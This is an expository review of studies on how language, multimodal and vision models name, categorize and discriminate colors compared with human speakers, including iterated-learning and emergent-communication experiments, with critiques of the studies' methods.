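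### English and Russian

Marjieh and colleagues ran such a test on GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, with hex codes in place of chips. They asked GPT-4 for 15 basic colors and gave that list to models and people alike. Each model named each chip ten times, with the list in a new order each time, and its most frequent answer counted as the chip's name. The researchers then repeated the experiment in Russian. For comparison, 103 English speakers and 51 Russian speakers named the same colors on a screen. These are the adjusted Rand scores against speakers of each language:

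| Model | English | Russian |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| GPT-3 | 0.39 | 0.35 |

All of these scores are well above chance, but two groups of English speakers scored 0.75 against each other. One of GPT-4's larger errors was calling 46 chips turquoise, when people used the word for only 15. The standard color names for web pages include four kinds of turquoise, which may have led GPT-4 to treat the word as more common than it is in speech.

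Russian is an interesting case because its speakers distinguish *siniy* from *goluboy*, and they also divide purples by lightness more often than English speakers do. GPT-4 made both distinctions:

| Russian word | Chips, GPT-4 | Chips, Russian speakers |
|---|---|---|
| *siniy* (darker blue) | 18 | 29 |
| *goluboy* (lighter blue) | 33 | 26 |
| *fioletovyy* (violet) | 27 | 32 |
| *lilovyy* (lilac) | 20 | 18 |

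The two blues together cover 51 chips for GPT-4 and 55 for speakers. The model's blue region was therefore about the right size, but *goluboy* extended too far into the darker shades. The prompt listed both words, but GPT-4 had to work out that lightness separates them. GPT-3.5 also separated light from dark blue, which suggests that a model can learn this distinction from text alone.

The same hex code thus got different names depending on the language of the prompt. Marjieh and colleagues give two possible explanations. The language may change how the model represents the color, or the model may have one representation and divide it up differently for each vocabulary. Names alone can't distinguish between these explanations, so a better test would be to collect similarity ratings in both languages. If language changes the representation, GPT-4 should rate a *siniy* color and a *goluboy*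 color as less alike when the prompt is in Russian.

### Measuring how much two naming systems share

Imel and Zaslavsky (2025), in *Evolution and compression in LLMs*, tested 39 models in English. Their alignment score is 1 minus the normalized information distance (NID), which works out as

alignment = I(X;Y) / max[H(X), H(Y)]

Here X is the speakers' word for a chip and Y is the model's word. The entropy H(X) is the average number of bits needed to record which word speakers use for a chip. The mutual information I(X;Y) is how many of those bits, on average, we already have if we know the model's word. Dividing I(X;Y) by the larger of H(X) and H(Y) keeps the score between 0 and 1.

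Take eight equally common chips in a row from green to blue. Speakers call the first four green and the last four blue, so their entropy is 1 bit. Five models might score as follows:

| Model's names for the eight chips | Shared bits | Larger entropy | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four green, then four blue | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Four "blue", then four "green" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Five green, then three blue | 0.55 | 1 | 0.55 |
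| Four words for two chips each | 1 | 2 | 0.50 |
| One word for all eight | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The second model swaps the two words and still gets a perfect score, because the score depends only on which chips are grouped together. The adjusted Rand index has the same property, which makes it useful for comparing languages that share no words. However, a high score does not prove that a model uses the right words. The fourth model never gives a green chip and a blue chip the same name, but it loses half its score because its names are more specific than the speakers'. A shift of one chip also lowers the score a lot here, though it would lower it much less on the full grid.

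### Which models come close to English

The 39 models come from six families: Gemini, Gemma 3, Llama 3, Qwen 2.5, Olmo 2 and the much older GPT-2. Some are base models, trained only to continue text. Others are instruction-tuned, which means they were trained further on requests paired with good responses.

In each prompt, Imel and Zaslavsky asked what color three numbers represented, such as [0.736, 0.131, 0.202], and listed 14 allowed answers: the eleven basic terms plus peach, lavender and maroon. The numbers are amounts of red, green and blue, from 0 to 1, in sRGB, the standard color space for screens. This example is a strong red, with the hex code #BC2134. Most of the open models did not reliably pick a word from the list, so Imel and Zaslavsky used the probability that the model gave each allowed word as the continuation of the prompt.

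No model matched the American English names that Lindsey and Brown had collected, but Gemini 2.0 and the largest instruction-tuned Gemma 3 came close. Many base models and some small instruction-tuned ones produced no coherent categories. Others made fewer distinctions than English speakers do, so their systems had lower complexity in the information bottleneck (IB) sense. Larger models and instruction-tuned models generally did better, but the instruction-tuned Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, aligned poorly with English.

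Imel and Zaslavsky find it striking that so many models trained on huge amounts of English fail such a simple task. The prompts may explain some of the failures. They gave colors as unlabeled numbers with up to eight decimal places, a format that is surely much rarer on web pages than hex codes. Adding "rgb=" before the numbers could improve naming, although the label gives no information about the color itself. The base models also had no examples to follow, and in Patel and Pavlick's experiment, GPT-3 did far better with examples than without. A base model that fails here may have learned a good deal about colors but be unable to identify the task from the prompt.

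The training history of Olmo 2 is consistent with this. Imel and Zaslavsky repeated the naming test, with the "rgb=" label, on released copies of the 32-billion-parameter base model from different points in training. Alignment rose only slightly during the first stage of training, on up to 6 trillion tokens of text, then jumped within the first 1,000 steps of a second stage, on a smaller, curated collection.

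The researchers take this as a sign that instruction tuning matters, since the second collection included instruction data. It also included academic and other high-quality text, so the jump could have another cause. But such a fast improvement suggests the model had already learned much of what it needed about colors and was now learning to use it in answers. Researchers could check this by training a linear probe to predict English color names from the hidden states just before and just after the jump.

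The instruction-tuned Olmo 2 32B and a small multimodal Qwen model that received color patches divided the chips more like speakers of Mayoruna, an Amazonian language in the World Color Survey, than like English speakers. Their training data must have contained very little Mayoruna, so they are unlikely to have copied its categories. Imel and Zaslavsky suggest that such models may have a general bias toward human-like categories even when they don't match English.

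This is possible, but the survey covers 110 languages, and any rough division of the grid into a few connected regions will resemble one of them. The rotation test that Regier and colleagues used on human languages would help show whether the resemblance is meaningful. If it is, shifting the model's boundaries along the hue axis should weaken the resemblance.

### How a model gets from a code to a name

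Imel and Zaslavsky also gave the instruction-tuned multimodal models color patches instead of numbers. The smaller models tended to name colors better from patches than from numbers, but the larger ones did no better, and some did worse. This suggests that the larger models' remaining disagreements with English speakers do not come from a lack of information about the color. The error may lie in how the language model chooses the word, since the same model does this for both numbers and images.

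Switching to CIELAB coordinates had a clearer effect. The researchers tested this on the four models that had done best with sRGB, and all four did worse, with much noisier categories. Marjieh and colleagues had found the same with GPT-4, although its similarity ratings held up in CIELAB.

A model can rate the CIELAB triples (60, 40, 20) and (62, 38, 22) as similar just by comparing the numbers, but to name them it must have learned that this part of CIELAB is a dusty pink. Web pages often print color names next to hex codes but seldom next to CIELAB coordinates, so Marjieh and colleagues suspect that GPT-4's naming depends heavily on the hex codes in its training data.

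So these models probably do not convert every notation into one internal color and then name that color, because then a change of notation should matter little. They seem to have learned to name colors from RGB values, but not equally well from CIELAB. Imel and Zaslavsky go further and see a key difference between how models and people represent color. But a person with perfect color vision couldn't name a color from its CIELAB coordinates either, without some training in the notation. The result is about how well models read a notation, and their representation of color could still be like ours.

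Marjieh and colleagues suggest instructing the model to convert the CIELAB coordinates to hex codes before answering. Another test would be to put a few dozen CIELAB triples with their names in the prompt, as Patel and Pavlick did with rotated RGB codes. If naming recovers after either change, the earlier errors came from the notation and not from a lack of color knowledge.

### Free naming of color patches

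Tests that give models a fixed list of color names don't show which names the models would otherwise use. In *Color Names in Vision-Language Models*, Gomez-Villa, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues (2025) asked six open multimodal models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, to name color patches without such a list.

They began with the 330 chips and asked for a single basic word. For 111 of the chips, they could compare the answers with a 1995 study of English speakers by Sturges and Whitfield. For the whole grid, they used two computer models of human color naming, NICE and Benavente:

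| Model | 111 chips, people's names | 330 chips, NICE | 330 chips, Benavente |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.1V | 100% | 78% | 76% |
| Molmo | 98% | 82% | 83% |
| JanusPro | 98% | 81% | 81% |
| InternVL2.5 | 94% | 74% | 70% |
| MiniCPM-V 4.5 | 88% | 64% | 66% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 83% | 65% | 65% |

The 111 chips are typical examples of their colors, on which people agree most. Gomez-Villa and colleagues conclude that the models do well on these and deviate on less typical colors. This is likely, because most of the boundaries between colors are in the rest of the grid. But the standard also changed, from people's names to the output of computer models that make their own errors, so we can't tell how much of the drop is due to the harder chips. A comparison with Lindsey and Brown's data, which cover the whole grid, would make this clearer.

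In the main experiment, the models named 957 colors, including many duller ones, 100 times each. All the models had 21 terms in common, which made up 68 percent of the answers. These were the eleven basic terms and ten others, including peach, teal, lavender and maroon, which are also separate categories for American speakers.

Beyond this shared core, the models differed a lot. GLM-4.1V and MiniCPM-V gave one of the 21 terms in more than 88 percent of their answers. When shown a strip of different blues, GLM-4.1V called them all "blue". Qwen used the shared terms only about half the time and added many descriptions such as "light blue" and "dark blue". Qwen was also less consistent, with only two names that it gave to at least one color in all 100 trials, compared with 24 for GLM-4.1V. American speakers also varied a lot when they chose their words freely, so inconsistency alone does not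 make a model unlike people. A fair test would compare the spread of a model's answers for each color with the spread among speakers.

Context also affected how the models named colors. When the researchers showed three-dimensional objects in the same 957 colors, Qwen's use of the shared terms rose from 55 to 90 percent. Another model, InternVL3, added words like "light" or "dark" in 54 percent of its answers for sofas but only 6 percent for cubes. We may therefore learn little from plain patches about how a model describes the colors in a photograph.

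Gomez-Villa and colleagues compared versions of InternVL3 that share a vision encoder but have language models of different sizes. The 21 shared terms made up 73 percent of answers with the 1-billion-parameter version, 60 percent with the 8-billion one and 79 percent with the 14-billion one, so there is no steady trend with size. "Brown" fell from 10 percent of answers in the smallest version to 3 percent in the 8-billion one. The language model evidently affects which color names the model gives, even when the design of the vision encoder stays the same. These figures do not show which version names colors most like people do.

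### Other languages

Gomez-Villa and colleagues also translated their prompt into nine languages and counted the terms that every model used in each:

| Language | Shared terms |
|---|---|
| Chinese | 22 |
| English | 21 |
| Spanish | 13 |
| German | 9 |
| Russian | 8 |
| Italian, Portuguese | 7 each |
| French, Japanese, Korean | 6 each |

They attribute the differences to training data dominated by English and Chinese, which is plausible. But the count is a poor measure of the models' color vocabulary because it excludes any term that even one model never uses. The model that is weakest in a language can therefore determine the total, as the researchers acknowledge. The Portuguese list contains the words for navy blue and light green but not the plain words for blue and green. It is hard to believe that a model learned *verde claro* but not *verde*, so one of the models probably phrased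 its answers in an unusual way.

The count also doesn't show where the boundaries fall, because the researchers did not compare the names with those of native speakers. The Russian experiment with GPT-4 is better evidence about the boundaries, though it covers only one language. Marjieh and colleagues note that their result may not extend to languages with less training text.

### Naming by models from 2026

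The models in these studies date from 2025 or earlier. In a small naming task in their 2026 benchmark, Yue and colleagues tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and five open models. The models used the eleven basic color terms to name eight patches from a standard photographic color chart. The researchers rendered each patch as it would look under five lights, from the orange light of a household bulb to bluish daylight.

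Under ordinary daylight, each model gave the expected name for only two or three of the eight patches. Nearly every model missed yellow, purple and brown. These scores are much lower than the 83 to 100 percent that small models achieved on typical chips, but the expected names did not come from people. Yue and colleagues chose the name whose reference point was nearest in straight-line CIELAB distance, which is a rough guide to how people see large color differences. Eight models from different companies disagreed with this formula in the same places, so the formula may be wrong, and a few dozen human answers would show whether it is.

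The benchmark also measured how often models gave a patch the same name when the light changed. Models scored between 68 and 85 percent, but a model could score well by repeating a wrong name. The smallest Qwen model, for instance, called nearly every warm-toned patch brown. On patches they had named as expected in daylight, seven of the eight models tied at 73 percent, and the three commercial models had no advantage. It is unclear how people would score, because a single patch gives few clues about the light falling on it.

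Larger and instruction-tuned models did better in the 2025 tests, so current models may well name the 330 chips more like speakers do. But the benchmark is too small and its reference names are too doubtful to show whether they do.

### From a word to a color

The reverse task is to choose the color that fits a given word. *Human-AI Perceptual Alignment by Playing Hues and Cues* (Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás and colleagues, 2026) takes this task from a board game in which players guess a color, out of 480 on the board, from a verbal clue. In an online version, 325 people each chose colors for 15 of 100 words, such as "banana", "winter" and "rage". The analysis left out nine who reported a color vision deficiency.

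The researchers tested 162 CLIP-style models. Each has one network for images and another for text, trained to give a picture and its caption similar embeddings. These models cannot produce text, so a model's answer is the color patch whose embedding is closest to the word's.

To decide whether an answer is acceptable, Alabau-Bosque and colleagues compared it with the spread of people's answers. They placed each color on a standard diagram with two coordinates, x and y, and measured how far the model's choice lay from the human average. If the two coordinates vary independently, the squared distance is

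D² = (Δx/σₓ)² + (Δy/σᵧ)²

where σₓ and σᵧ are the standard deviations of people's answers. An answer fails if D² is above 5.99, which should happen to about one human answer in twenty if those answers follow a normal distribution. With standard deviations of 0.02 for x and 0.04 for y, for example, an error of 0.06 fails in the x direction (D² = 9) but passes in the y direction (D² = 2.25). The full formula also allows for correlation between x and y.

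Applying the same rule to each person's answer gives a human failure rate. Here it is next to the averages for three groups of models:

| Type of word | People | MobileCLIP | SigLIP | Original CLIP designs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| Animals | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.21 |
| Plants | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Minerals | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| Environment | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.31 |
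| Subjective ideas | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.26 |
| Pop culture | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.29 |

Most groups of models fail more often on abstract words than on physical things, but so do people, and MobileCLIP fails less often than people on subjective ideas. The table therefore supports only a milder version of the researchers' conclusion that the models do well with physical things and that their agreement with people collapses for abstract and cultural ideas. The test is also more lenient where people disagree, because a wide spread of human answers makes more colors acceptable. The diagram leaves out lightness, so it barely separates brown from a brighter orange, or navy from a lighter blue of the same hue.

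The models most often chose yellow for "banana" and pink for "pig", as people did, but green for "wheat" and a grayish blue for "apple", "toad" and "axolotl". That grayish blue is the least colorful cell on the board, and some models seem to choose it by default when a word has no strong link to any patch. The error on "apple" need not mean that the models don't associate apples with red. Captions about apples accompany photographs of apples, so a plain patch of color may be an unusual input for these models.

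As a control, Alabau-Bosque and colleagues gave the models 16 inputs without a color meaning, such as numbers, words like "the" and random strings. Of the 162 models, 45 usually chose the grayish cell, 44 kept returning to one stronger color, and 73 had no consistent preference. A model that picks blue for random strings will also pick blue for "winter" and appear to understand the word. Tests in which people agree on the answer need this control, but most studies of color in models do not include it.

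Models that generate text may do better at this task. Mukherjee and colleagues found that GPT-4's ratings of how well colors fit concepts often agreed with people's, but their study used different words and a different score. Alabau-Bosque and colleagues propose extending the game to text-generating models, which would allow a direct comparison.

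## What categories do models form when the words are new?

A model that names color chips as English speakers do may have copied the names from text, so researchers also teach models invented words. A model that learns "tovo" and "feglu" from a few labeled examples has to infer which other colors each word covers. It can't copy these names from text, but it might still use a category it learned with an English name instead of grouping the colors by similarity.

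A learner's answers after one round depend heavily on the examples it happened to get, so they reveal little about the learner itself. Iterated learning reduces this problem by building a chain in which each learner studies examples taken from the previous learner's answers. Small preferences add up along the chain, while the influence of the first examples fades.

### What a chain of learners reveals

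In 2007 Thomas Griffiths and Michael Kalish proved that some chains settle on the learners' prior, which is how probable they consider each naming system before they see any examples. The proof assumes that all learners have the same prior p(h) over naming systems h and make the same correct assumption about how a system produces examples, p(d|h). After seeing examples d, a learner works out the posterior probability of each system,

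p(h|d) = p(d|h) p(h) / p(d)

and then adopts a system at random with these probabilities. Suppose that one learner in the chain already holds each system with its prior probability. Examples d then turn up with probability p(d), and the next learner adopts system h′ with probability

Σ p(h′|d) p(d) = p(h′)

where the sum runs over all possible sets of examples. The prior therefore passes unchanged from learner to learner. A chain that starts elsewhere moves toward it, as long as any system can eventually lead to any other.

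For example, suppose two naming systems, A and B, have prior probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. Each learner sees one example, which points to the teacher's system with a probability of 0.75 and to the other with a probability of 0.25. An example that points to A raises the learner's probability for A to 0.92, and one that points to B lowers it to 0.57. If the chain starts from B, the probability that a learner adopts A is 0.66 in the first generation, 0.78 in the second and 0.80 in the third.

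The result changes if learners always adopt the more probable system. A is more probable after either example, so every learner adopts it, and an 80 percent preference for A produces the same result as a 100 percent preference. The end of a chain therefore shows which systems learners favor, but we can't tell how strongly they favor them unless we know how they choose between systems.

### Thirteen generations of people

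Xu, Dowman and Griffiths (2013), in *Cultural transmission results in convergence towards colour term universals*, ran such chains with English speakers in Berkeley. The main analysis covers 20 chains of 13 people, four chains for each vocabulary size from two to six words. Each chain began with a random assignment of words to the 330 chips. The first participant saw six chips for every word in the vocabulary, each shown with its assigned word, and then labeled all 330 without feedback. The examples stayed on the screen, so nobody had to memorize them. A random sample of the answers became the next participant's examples.

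The random patchworks soon turned into regular regions. To compare two naming systems C and C′, the researchers used the variation of information,

VI = H(C) + H(C′) − 2 I(C;C′)

which is the two entropies minus twice the information the systems share. It is 0 for identical systems. From the fourth generation on, the distance between the chains and the languages of the World Color Survey did not differ significantly from the typical distance among those languages. Shifting the final systems along the hue axis made the match worse, so regular shapes alone do not explain it.

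Since the participants all spoke English, Xu and colleagues also had nine people label the chips with six English words. The chains ended up with systems that differed more from these English systems than the English systems did from one another. The researchers conclude that participants did not simply apply English categories.

This control is weaker than it looks, because most of the chains had fewer than six words. Suppose a participant with two words merged six equally large English categories, three under each word. The entropies would be 1 bit for the participant's system and 2.58 bits for English, and the shared information would be 1 bit, so the distance would be 1.58 bits even though every boundary came from English. Xu and colleagues accept that only speakers of many different languages could settle the question.

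### The same chains with language models

Imel and Zaslavsky repeated the experiment with four instruction-tuned models: Gemini 2.0, Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 32B. The prompt did not mention color. Each example listed a chip's RGB values under "Features" and an invented word, such as "Narp", under "Label". Chains with two to six words began with the same random examples as the human chains, and the researchers added a 14-word condition to compare with English.

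Each generation had three steps:

1. The model received six examples per word, which makes 12 examples for two words and 84 for 14.
2. It labeled all 330 chips, one per prompt. Each prompt repeated the examples and added the model's ten latest answers as a rough substitute for short-term memory.
3. A random sample of these answers became the examples for the next generation.

A chain ran for up to 13 generations and stopped early if the model used a single word for everything twice in a row.

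All four models came close to the information bottleneck (IB) curve within about four generations, and their systems grew more similar to those of human languages. Gemini's final systems covered about the same range of complexity as the survey's languages and the human chains. The other three models settled on simpler systems, although many of their chains first became more complex and then slowly lost distinctions.

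Imel and Zaslavsky suggest that Gemini did better because it is better at learning from examples in a prompt. They tested whether each model could repeat the labels given in its prompt. With up to six words, all four models got about 80 percent or more right, but with 14 words only Gemini reached that level, and only occasionally. Four smaller models did much worse than these four, with 19 of their 20 chains ending with one word for all colors and the other with two.

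The way the models chose their labels may also have favored simple systems. In a talk about the study, Imel and Zaslavsky describe taking the most probable label, and the settings in the paper also favor likely labels. As in the example with systems A and B, this can turn a mild preference for simplicity into a collapse. The models also labeled one chip at a time instead of drawing a whole naming system from a posterior. The theorem about priors therefore does not strictly apply, and the final systems show only roughly what the models favor.

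### Were the categories new?

Even without the word "color," a model can still recognize the numbers as a color. If it recognizes [0.736, 0.131, 0.202] as a strong red, it can treat "tovo" as a translation of "red" and apply it to the same range of colors.

A pilot experiment on Shepard circles suggests that this kind of recognition matters. These circles differ in size and in the angle of a line drawn inside them, and psychologists have long used them to study categories. Imel and Zaslavsky gave Gemini 64 such circles and four invented words. When the prompt gave each circle's radius and angle as numbers, Gemini had difficulty. When it received pictures instead, its categories became more compact over the generations and reflected both size and angle.

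The researchers' explanation is that color codes are common online, while hardly any text links such radius–angle pairs to how the circles look. This is plausible, but it implies that Gemini did well with color partly because it knew what the numbers stood for. A model with a general tendency to form good categories from unlabeled numbers should have done well with the circles too.

Exchanging the red and green values in every triple would be a good test of whether a model recognizes colors or only compares numbers. The strong red above would become [0.131, 0.736, 0.202], a vivid green, but all straight-line distances between triples would stay the same. If the model only compares numbers, it should group the chips much as before. A model that recognizes colors should form groups that suit the exchanged colors, and these would fit human languages less well once the researchers mapped them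 back to the original chips.

A second objection is that any learner will turn a random patchwork into compact regions if it gives nearby points the same label. Imel and Zaslavsky tested this with a nearest-neighbor program, which labels each chip like the example with the closest RGB values. With 14 words, Gemini's systems were more efficient than the program's and closer to human languages. The leading open models matched human languages less well than the program did, so their chains in this condition provide no evidence of anything beyond simple grouping.

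For Gemini, the comparison only partly answers the objection. The researchers ran it only with 14 words, a condition that has no human chains and in which Gemini often failed to recall the examples. The program also uses RGB distances, so Gemini might have beaten it by having a better measure of color distance, without any preference for efficient categories. Testing a nearest-neighbor program that uses CIELAB distances would help distinguish these two explanations.

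The rotation check tests more directly whether compactness explains the results, because a shifted system is just as regular on the grid. Shifting Gemini's final systems made them clearly less efficient and less like human languages, while the results for the other three models were less conclusive. So Gemini's boundaries are placed where they suit human color space, but boundaries borrowed from English could pass the same check.

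Efficiency alone is also easy to achieve, so similarity to human languages is the more informative score. Carlsson, Dubhashi and Regier (2023), in *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems*, generated artificial naming systems by picking three to ten chips at random as category centers. Each chip then most often got the word of the nearest center in CIELAB color space. These systems tended to be more efficient than the languages in the survey, although 38 percent of them were clearly unlike any of those languages.

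Gemini scored higher than the human chains on both efficiency and similarity to the survey's languages. A model that learned exactly as people do should score about the same as they do, so the higher scores do not make Gemini more human-like. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025) reports a related gap for concepts more generally. By its measure, clusters derived from language models balance compression and meaning better than human categories do. With color, the gap may only reflect human mistakes, since people are likely to make some when labeling 330 chips, and mistakes lower both scores. Gemini and the human participants began with the same random examples, so researchers could check whether matching chains ended with similar boundaries.

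The experiment shows that Gemini can develop and maintain human-like color categories without color words in the prompt, but not that it would have formed them without having learned color words from people.

### Networks that begin without words

Small networks trained from scratch start with no human vocabulary. Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2021), in *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems*, trained pairs of them to play a game. The speaker received a color chip and sent one of 1,024 possible words to the listener, which had to pick that chip from a pair. The only training signal was whether the listener chose correctly.

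In 60 successful runs, the networks' naming systems were about as efficient as human ones and had a similar range of complexity, from 0.84 to 2.8 bits. The game also allowed more complex systems. In the version with the most similar pairs of chips, the best networks won 95 percent of rounds with a 2.5-bit system, while a clustering method found a 5.39-bit system that won every round.

Chaabouni and colleagues traced the simplicity to using separate words. When they let the speaker send blends of words during training, the naming systems became more complex, and with the strongest blending they also became less efficient. Efficient color naming therefore doesn't require anything specific to human biology. But the networks' categories differed somewhat from human ones, as many efficient systems do.

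Carlsson and colleagues produced color systems closer to those of human languages by combining communication with iterated learning. In each generation, a new speaker learned from 300 chip–word pairs produced by the previous speaker. The new speaker then played a game with a listener, and both received a higher reward the closer the listener's guess was to the right color. Iterated learning alone produced systems that were often too simple, and about 6 percent of them had only one word. Communication alone often produced systems more complex than any in the survey. Combining them kept complexity within the human range, even when the networks could use 100 words.

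The combination also changed systems that started out efficient but unlike any human language. Their average distance to the nearest language in the survey fell from 0.38 to 0.25 on a version of the normalized information distance. With three words, most runs ended near a division that real languages use, even though the IB optimum is a different division.

These results help explain why three of the four language models drifted toward simple systems, because their chains involved learning but no communication. They also make Gemini's richer systems more surprising. Gemini may have kept its distinctions because it learned well from the examples, or because it could relate the new words to English categories. Participants in the human chains had the same two advantages.

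The small networks had a different advantage, because they received the chips as CIELAB coordinates, in which distances roughly match how different colors look to people. The color game in *Towards Human-Like Emergent Communication via Utility, Informativeness, and Complexity* also uses CIELAB. These experiments show which categories can arise once a learner has roughly human distances, but not whether it would acquire those distances. Repeating the experiments with RGB values would show how much the results depend on CIELAB.

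### When networks change words they have learned

In *Modeling Human-Like Color Naming Behavior in Context*, Zhang, Ürker and colleagues (2026) first trained networks on English color words from about 12,400 descriptions by human players. The networks then used these words in a game with three colors per round. Because the words were not new, the study tests how communication changes a vocabulary learned from people.

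The researchers measured convexity, which is high when the colors between members of a category also belong to it. A category's score is the fraction of chips in the smallest convex region around it that belong to the category. If a word covers the first, second, third and sixth chips in a row, that region contains six chips and the score is 4/6, or 0.67. The overall score is the average over all words.

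The human players' vocabulary scored 0.32. A speaker that had practiced with a single listener scored only 0.24, perhaps because the two networks had settled on private conventions. Zhang and colleagues therefore tried more listeners, and they also repeated the examples of rare words in the initial training:

| Listeners | No repetition | Moderate repetition | Strong repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
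| 1 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| 30 | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.26 |

With 30 listeners, the networks' categories were about as convex as human ones, or slightly more convex, unless the repetition was strong. A vocabulary with one word for everything would score 1, so a higher score is not always better. Before the game, networks trained without repetition scored 0.60, but they used only about 14 words, while the human data had 49.

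Convexity also doesn't measure whether a word still covers the right colors. With 30 listeners and no repetition, the convexity score of 0.31 almost equaled the human score, but the category centers had moved an average of 49 CIELAB units from their English positions, farther than in any other condition.

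## Does training on images give models human color distances?

Small networks that develop color words in games often receive colors as CIELAB coordinates, so the distances between their inputs already roughly match the differences people see. Vision encoders and multimodal models start from pixel values, and equal changes in those values do not look equally large to people. Adding 40 to a color's green value, for example, usually changes how it looks more than adding 40 to its blue value. To judge color differences as people do, a model has to correct for this somewhere between the pixels and its output.

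Pixel values alone approximate human color distances fairly well. In the 93-color experiment, straight-line distances in RGB correlated at 0.60 with people's ratings. So a moderate correlation between an encoder's distances and people's ratings doesn't prove that training taught the encoder anything about how colors look.

### Which differences do models miss?

A discrimination threshold is the smallest color difference an observer can reliably detect. *Vision Language Models Inherit Human Color Perception* measured these thresholds in Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model. Both models receive exact pixel values, so in principle they could detect a difference of a single unit. The models had to pick the odd color out of a set, say whether two colors were the same, and match colors in groups of three.

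The researchers then looked for the measure of color difference that best predicted the models' performance. For both models and all three tasks, CIEDE2000 did better than straight-line distance in sRGB, linear RGB (which is proportional to the amount of light) and XYZ (the CIE's older color coordinates). Nothing beyond the CIEDE2000 difference helped predict the answers when the colors had the same lightness, but when lightness varied too, some directions of change were consistently easier or harder than the formula implies.

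So the models' errors follow a human pattern, but the three rival measures are easy to beat because none is meant to match perception. The pattern also doesn't show how good the models are.

The paper also traces where the pattern arises in Qwen. The model first cuts an image into small squares and turns each one into a list of numbers, called a patch embedding. These embeddings followed sRGB distances closely (R² = 0.97, where 1 is a perfect fit) and CIEDE2000 much less well (0.46). This is what we should expect from the arithmetic. For a plain patch with RGB values c, the first step computes

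e = Wc + b

where W and b are the same for every color. Two patches therefore differ by

e₁ − e₂ = W(c₁ − c₂)

so the distance between them depends only on the difference in their RGB values, wherever in color space they lie. Human thresholds vary from one region of color to another, and no choice of W can reproduce that. Any human-like pattern has to arise in later layers, as the researchers conclude.

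### Fifty encoders and a score below chance

The colors that people cannot tell from a given color form a small region around it, roughly an ellipse if lightness is constant. Ehab and colleagues tested whether some 50 vision encoders have similar regions. They took the ellipses from the CIEDE2000 formula and did not collect new human data. For each reference color, at four levels of saturation, they describe these steps:

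1. Draw the ellipse, and around it a circle whose radius is twice the ellipse's longer radius.
2. Sample 500 colors in the circle, 250 of them inside the ellipse and 250 outside.
3. Select the 250 colors whose embeddings are most similar to that of the reference color.
4. Count the colors that are both selected and inside the ellipse, and divide by the number that are at least one of the two.

A perfect encoder would score 1. The best encoder, AIM-v2, averaged about 0.22 and was trained on both images and text. Encoders trained on images without labels or captions generally did better than those trained to classify images. Encoders trained with text were at both the top and the bottom of the ranking. VGG16, a much older classifier, scored about as well as far larger recent models. Ehab and colleagues conclude that human-like sensitivity to color does not emerge naturally from current training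 on images.

However, guessing would give a higher score than any of these encoders got. If we select 250 of the 500 colors at random, about 125 will lie inside the ellipse. The selected colors and the colors inside the ellipse then make up 250 + 250 − 125 = 375 different colors, so the score is 125/375, or 1/3. A score of 0.22 means that only about 90 of the selected colors lie inside the ellipse, and guessing would rarely produce fewer than 110. Taken literally, the result means that all the encoders tend to treat shades outside the ellipse as closer to the reference than shades inside it, which is hard to believe of so many different networks.

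The paper gives no chance level and does not explain the low scores, but one remark suggests that the scores were not calculated as described. Ehab and colleagues write that high scores are easier to reach with smaller ellipses. Under the described method, with 250 colors inside every ellipse and 250 selected, guessing would score 1/3 whatever the ellipse's size. If the sampled colors were instead spread evenly over the circle, the score for guessing would depend on the ellipse's shape, because a rounder ellipse fills more of its circle. By the CIEDE2000 formula, the small ellipses at low saturation tend to be rounder, which could explain the remark.

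The following scores are for an ellipse twice as long as it is wide, which is about the shape CIEDE2000 gives for many saturated colors. In the even version, the ellipse contains an eighth of the colors and the encoder selects an eighth:

| How the colors are selected | Half the colors inside the ellipse | Colors spread evenly |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.33 | 0.07 |
| Nearest to the reference in CIELAB | 0.86 | 0.64 |
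| By the best encoder (reported score) | 0.22 | 0.22 |

If the colors were spread evenly, the best encoder did about three times as well as guessing, though still much worse than plain CIELAB distance. Alternatively, the code may have selected the least similar colors by mistake, which would push every reasonable encoder below 1/3 and reverse the ranking. Until someone repeats the calculation, neither the score of 0.22 nor the ranking of training methods is reliable.

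### Thresholds read by a trained classifier

Another study of vision encoders, *Deep Pursuit of Perceptually Uniform Colour Space*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion. The researchers trained a linear classifier on the networks' internal activations, leaving the networks themselves unchanged. The classifier received four images of the same shape, one of them in a different color, and had to find the odd one. The researchers then adjusted the odd color until the classifier was right 62.5 percent of the time, halfway between guessing and a perfect score. They repeated this for 125 reference colors, shifting the odd color away from each in many directions, which gave 3,152 thresholds for each layer tested.

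The thresholds resembled human ones. For example, the networks were more sensitive to changes in hue than to changes in saturation, as people are. In one layer of the caption-trained CLIP, the typical threshold was about 2.6 CIEDE2000 units, slightly higher than the human threshold. Networks trained on captions and networks trained to classify photographs were about equally close to people. The design of the network mattered more, and vision transformers were closer to people than convolutional networks were.

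The researchers also trained a small network to transform RGB into a new space in which all of an encoder's thresholds had the same length. Distances in this space predicted measured human ellipses better than CIEDE2000 did, although the training used no human data. But this advantage hardly changed during training. The researchers infer that the small network's random starting weights had a large influence, so the advantage may have little to do with the encoder's thresholds.

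The sensitivity to hue may come from the images themselves. The conference abstract *The “super-importance of hue” in psychophysics, physiology, and AI* reports that people were more sensitive to hue than to saturation for orangish colors but not for purplish ones. Objects in several image collections were overwhelmingly orangish, and networks trained on such images showed a similar advantage for hue. Fine distinctions among orangish colors are the most useful for people or networks that have to tell ripe fruit from unripe, or one face from another.

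### Large differences

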